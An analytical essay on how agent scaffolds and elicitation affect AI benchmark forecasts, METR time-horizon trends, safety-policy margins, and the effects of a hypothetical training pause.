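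| | Simple scaffold | Better scaffold | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the forecast | 33% | 62.2% | 3.3 |
| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% | 5.7 |
| Outcome in early 2026 | 74% | 80.8% | 1.5 |

The high forecast was about six points too high, within the method's usual error, but the low one was 20 points too low. By a rough calculation from its curve, simple scaffolds would not reach 74% until about November 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the low forecast was conservative because it left out the new reasoning models and their use of extra compute.

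The forecast gap was 33 points, but the actual gap was about seven. Even some of those seven points may come from a difference between models, since Opus 4.6 came out after the models Lieret and colleagues tested. A more elaborate scaffold than Anthropic's might have scored higher.

One reason for the smaller gap is that developers trained models to do more of what scaffolds had done, which Guo and colleagues call internalisation. Another is that the simple scaffold used in 2025 was weak. A model of the same name, though possibly a later version, scored 49% with Anthropic's own simple scaffold. Using 49% instead of 33% as the baseline lowers the odds ratio in the first row from 3.3 to 1.7 and removes most of the apparent narrowing. Under either explanation, the gap in the data was a poor guide to the gap a year later.

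The predicted dates depended heavily on the scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with standard elicitation, 22 months later. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the two dates were only six months apart. They think the gap was smaller because people had put much less work into scaffolds for Cybench. A small gap between two forecasts may therefore mean only that little work has gone into scaffolds for that benchmark.

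Forecasts of the scaffolds' own progress are harder to check. One group extended Davidson and colleagues' survey to estimate how quickly the compute-equivalent gain from post-training enhancements grows, but called its rates very rough and concluded that better forecasts would need new experiments. Checking the rates properly would require scoring the same models with and without each year's enhancements, along with plain models trained on different amounts of compute. The closest later figure, Epoch AI's estimate of the gain from reasoning models, ranges from 1x to 100x, which is too wide to confirm or rule out any plausible rate.

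### Three ways to measure progress

To measure how much AI has improved, people may keep the scaffold fixed, use the best scaffold available at each date, or rerun old models in today's scaffold. These three methods can give very different answers, as the leaderboard entries that Hu and colleagues collected from SWE-bench Verified show.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% |
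| Claude 4 Sonnet, three months later | 64.9% | 70.4% |

Three months of model development added about 12 points with mini-SWE-agent as the fixed scaffold and 4 with OpenHands. A fixed scaffold is the right choice for comparing models, or for a company that won't change its software and wants to know how much a new model will help, but the result applies only to that scaffold.

A frozen set-up can also miss progress that developers make elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not recently focused training on this kind of set-up, and cautions that it has too little earlier data to detect a change reliably.

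Scores from the best scaffold available at each date show what someone with the right software could do with AI at the time. This trend is the most relevant one for forecasts about jobs or dangerous uses. If the best scaffold had been mini-SWE-agent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and OpenHands three months later, the best score would have risen by 17.6 points, from 52.8% to 70.4%.

Running the old model in the new scaffold then shows how much of that rise could have come earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.4% in OpenHands, so the old model could already have gained 13.6 of the 17.6 points. That score was also higher than the new model's score in the minimal scaffold. Tests of this kind estimate past elicitation gaps, and they are the best available guide to how much today's models might still improve without further training.

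### How scaffold errors compare with other errors

For strong models in working scaffolds, the scaffold error is probably smaller than several other errors in METR's trend. METR found little difference between its own scaffolds and the developers' products, and a gain of five points would equal only about a month and a half on the trend. For comparison, the table includes a much larger scaffold error of a factor of 2. The last column converts each factor into time using the 131-day doubling time.

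| Source of error | Possible effect on the horizon | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| A scaffold that halves the measured horizon | 2 times | 131 days |
| Leaving out people's failed attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 times | 47 to 73 days |
| A systematic error in the human times | 2.3 times either way | 157 days |
| Confidence interval for Opus 4.6 | 2.3 times lower to 5.5 times higher | 154 days down, 322 days up |

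The second and third rows come from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR's method counts only successful human attempts and treats the resulting time as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts and other uncertainties in the human times, the horizons changed considerably, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The slope could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, because the human times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

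The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because few of METR's tasks are hard enough to measure its 50% horizon precisely. The most informative tasks are those the model solves about half the time. Critics have pointed out that 82 of the 228 tasks take people four minutes or less, and that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of those. Adding long tasks is slow because someone has to design each one and people then have to spend days attempting it. For 29% of the existing tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

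Doubling the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks become steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer, except between about two and 30 minutes, where the difficulty hardly changes. A model can therefore go from three to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. In that range, between about two and 30 minutes, a small improvement to the scaffold would look like a large jump in the horizon.

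The choice of trend line can also matter more than the scaffold. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at about five hours, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of around 210 days historically but only 135 days in 2025. Starting from Opus 4.5's release, a 210-day doubling time gives a horizon of about 19 hours at the end of 2026, while METR's 131 days gives about 42 hours. Cotra had allowed for some acceleration, but by March, after Opus 4.6's result, called the forecast much too conservative. No plausible correction for the scaffold would have changed the forecast as much as using the faster trend.

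### When the model lacks the context

The software engineer Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, argues in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* that the trend may bend for a reason that involves scaffolds. An agent asked for a simple command-line calculator should not also build a crash-reporting system, but leaving out automated tests would be negligent if the user plans to release the program to the public. A senior engineer knows which situation applies, often without being told.

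A newly hired engineer in charge of a large project would first read code and documents, talk to other teams and do small starter tasks. Yang sees three ways for a model to get the same knowledge. Somebody could write it all down, but would have to do so again for every project. The model could look for it, which may mean questioning people. Or the model could learn on the job over months, if researchers find a way for models to keep learning. Even then, some experience would take a model as long to acquire as it takes a person. Yang expects an abrupt change in the trend when a task needs more context than a scaffold can supply while the model works.

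METR's tasks can't show such a change, because they are self-contained by design. METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge. If Yang is right, the benchmark trend could continue while progress in real work slows.

Data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) fit this picture. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own work. Naam compared these estimates with the horizons that METR's tests would probably give, which he inferred from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading model of September 2026, Naam's method gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and implies that OpenAI's estimate is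 about 12 minutes.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 660 days at METR's rate, so it is much larger than any likely scaffold error. If the factor stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about 22 months. Naam finds that it grew between June and October, which would mean slower progress in real work than on the benchmark.

The comparison relies on benchmark horizons that are inferred, not measured, and some of the tasks that employees assigned may have been impossible, an objection Naam also discusses. Employees may also give a better model harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. Real work also requires judgement that models may lack, so missing context is only one possible explanation. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models had still improved, from "clearly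 below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Opus 5.5.

To the extent that an agent fails because it lacks context, connecting it to the company's records and staff will help more than waiting for the next model. A team should be careful about using METR's trend to decide how long to wait, because its agent may be failing for a reason the trend doesn't cover.

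### Safety margins

A developer that has to act before a model becomes dangerously capable needs a margin for improvements that come after the test. Suppose a safety policy requires new protections at a horizon of 40 hours. Better scaffolds might double a model's horizon while it is in use, and new models might extend the horizon by a further factor of about 1.6 in the three months before the next test. The developer should then act once the measured horizon reaches 40/(2 × 1.6), or about 12 hours.

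This was roughly the estimate for Opus 4.6, but the upper end of its interval was 66 hours. METR's test could not have made a developer 95% sure that its model stayed below 40 hours, however good the scaffold was. Adding longer tasks to the test would have helped more than further elicitation.

The margin for scaffolds also depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retest it whenever a better scaffold appears and restrict access if necessary. If the weights are public or stolen, the margin has to cover years of later scaffold improvements.

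Some thresholds concern the speed of progress instead of its level. Anthropic's policy has one for AI that makes overall capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated the company and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

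A constant elicitation gap does not affect the measured speed of progress, but a shrinking one could be mistaken for acceleration. At the old rate of one doubling every 131 days, time horizons double 2.8 times a year. For progress to look twice as fast for a year, the gap would have to shrink by another 2.8 doublings, a factor of about 7, which is hard to believe for leading models in good scaffolds. For progress to look 1.3 times as fast, the gap would have to shrink by a factor of only 1.8, so better elicitation could plausibly explain a result at the bottom of METR's interval.

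### A pause in training

If governments or developers paused the training of new models, engineers could still improve the scaffolds around existing ones. At one doubling every 131 days, a one-year pause would forgo 2.8 doublings, a sevenfold increase in the horizon. If existing models had an elicitation gap of 2 and engineers closed it completely during that year, the horizon would still double. The pause would then prevent about two-thirds of the growth, measured in doublings, and regulators would have to keep testing models whose weights had not changed.

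A second year would bring smaller gains, because the easy improvements would be gone. Automatic scaffold search might find those quickly, since existing models can run it and it has found little to improve in scaffolds that were already good. Cheaper computing would let agents make more attempts at each task, but prices would probably fall more slowly than they do now, because much of the recent drop came from switching to new models.

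How a pause defines training matters more than any of this. The o1, o3 and GPT-5 models reportedly shared one base model, so 18 months of OpenAI's progress could have happened under a pause that covered only the first large training run, but not under one that also covered post-training.

Researchers could also use a pause to prepare better training methods for when it ends. Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of enhancements, examines a related case in which AI speeds up AI research while total compute stays fixed. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute. But some methods may work only at larger scales, and researchers who couldn't train bigger models would not discover them. In a full pause they couldn't test new training methods at all, which would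 limit their preparation.

The retention fraction, r, determines what happens to the scaffold gains after the pause. If r is near zero, the first new models won't need the scaffolds to do the same work, and the horizon will return to the old trend about a year late. If r is near one, the scaffolds will help the new models as much as they helped the old ones, and the first release after the pause will improve on the last release before it by more than usual.
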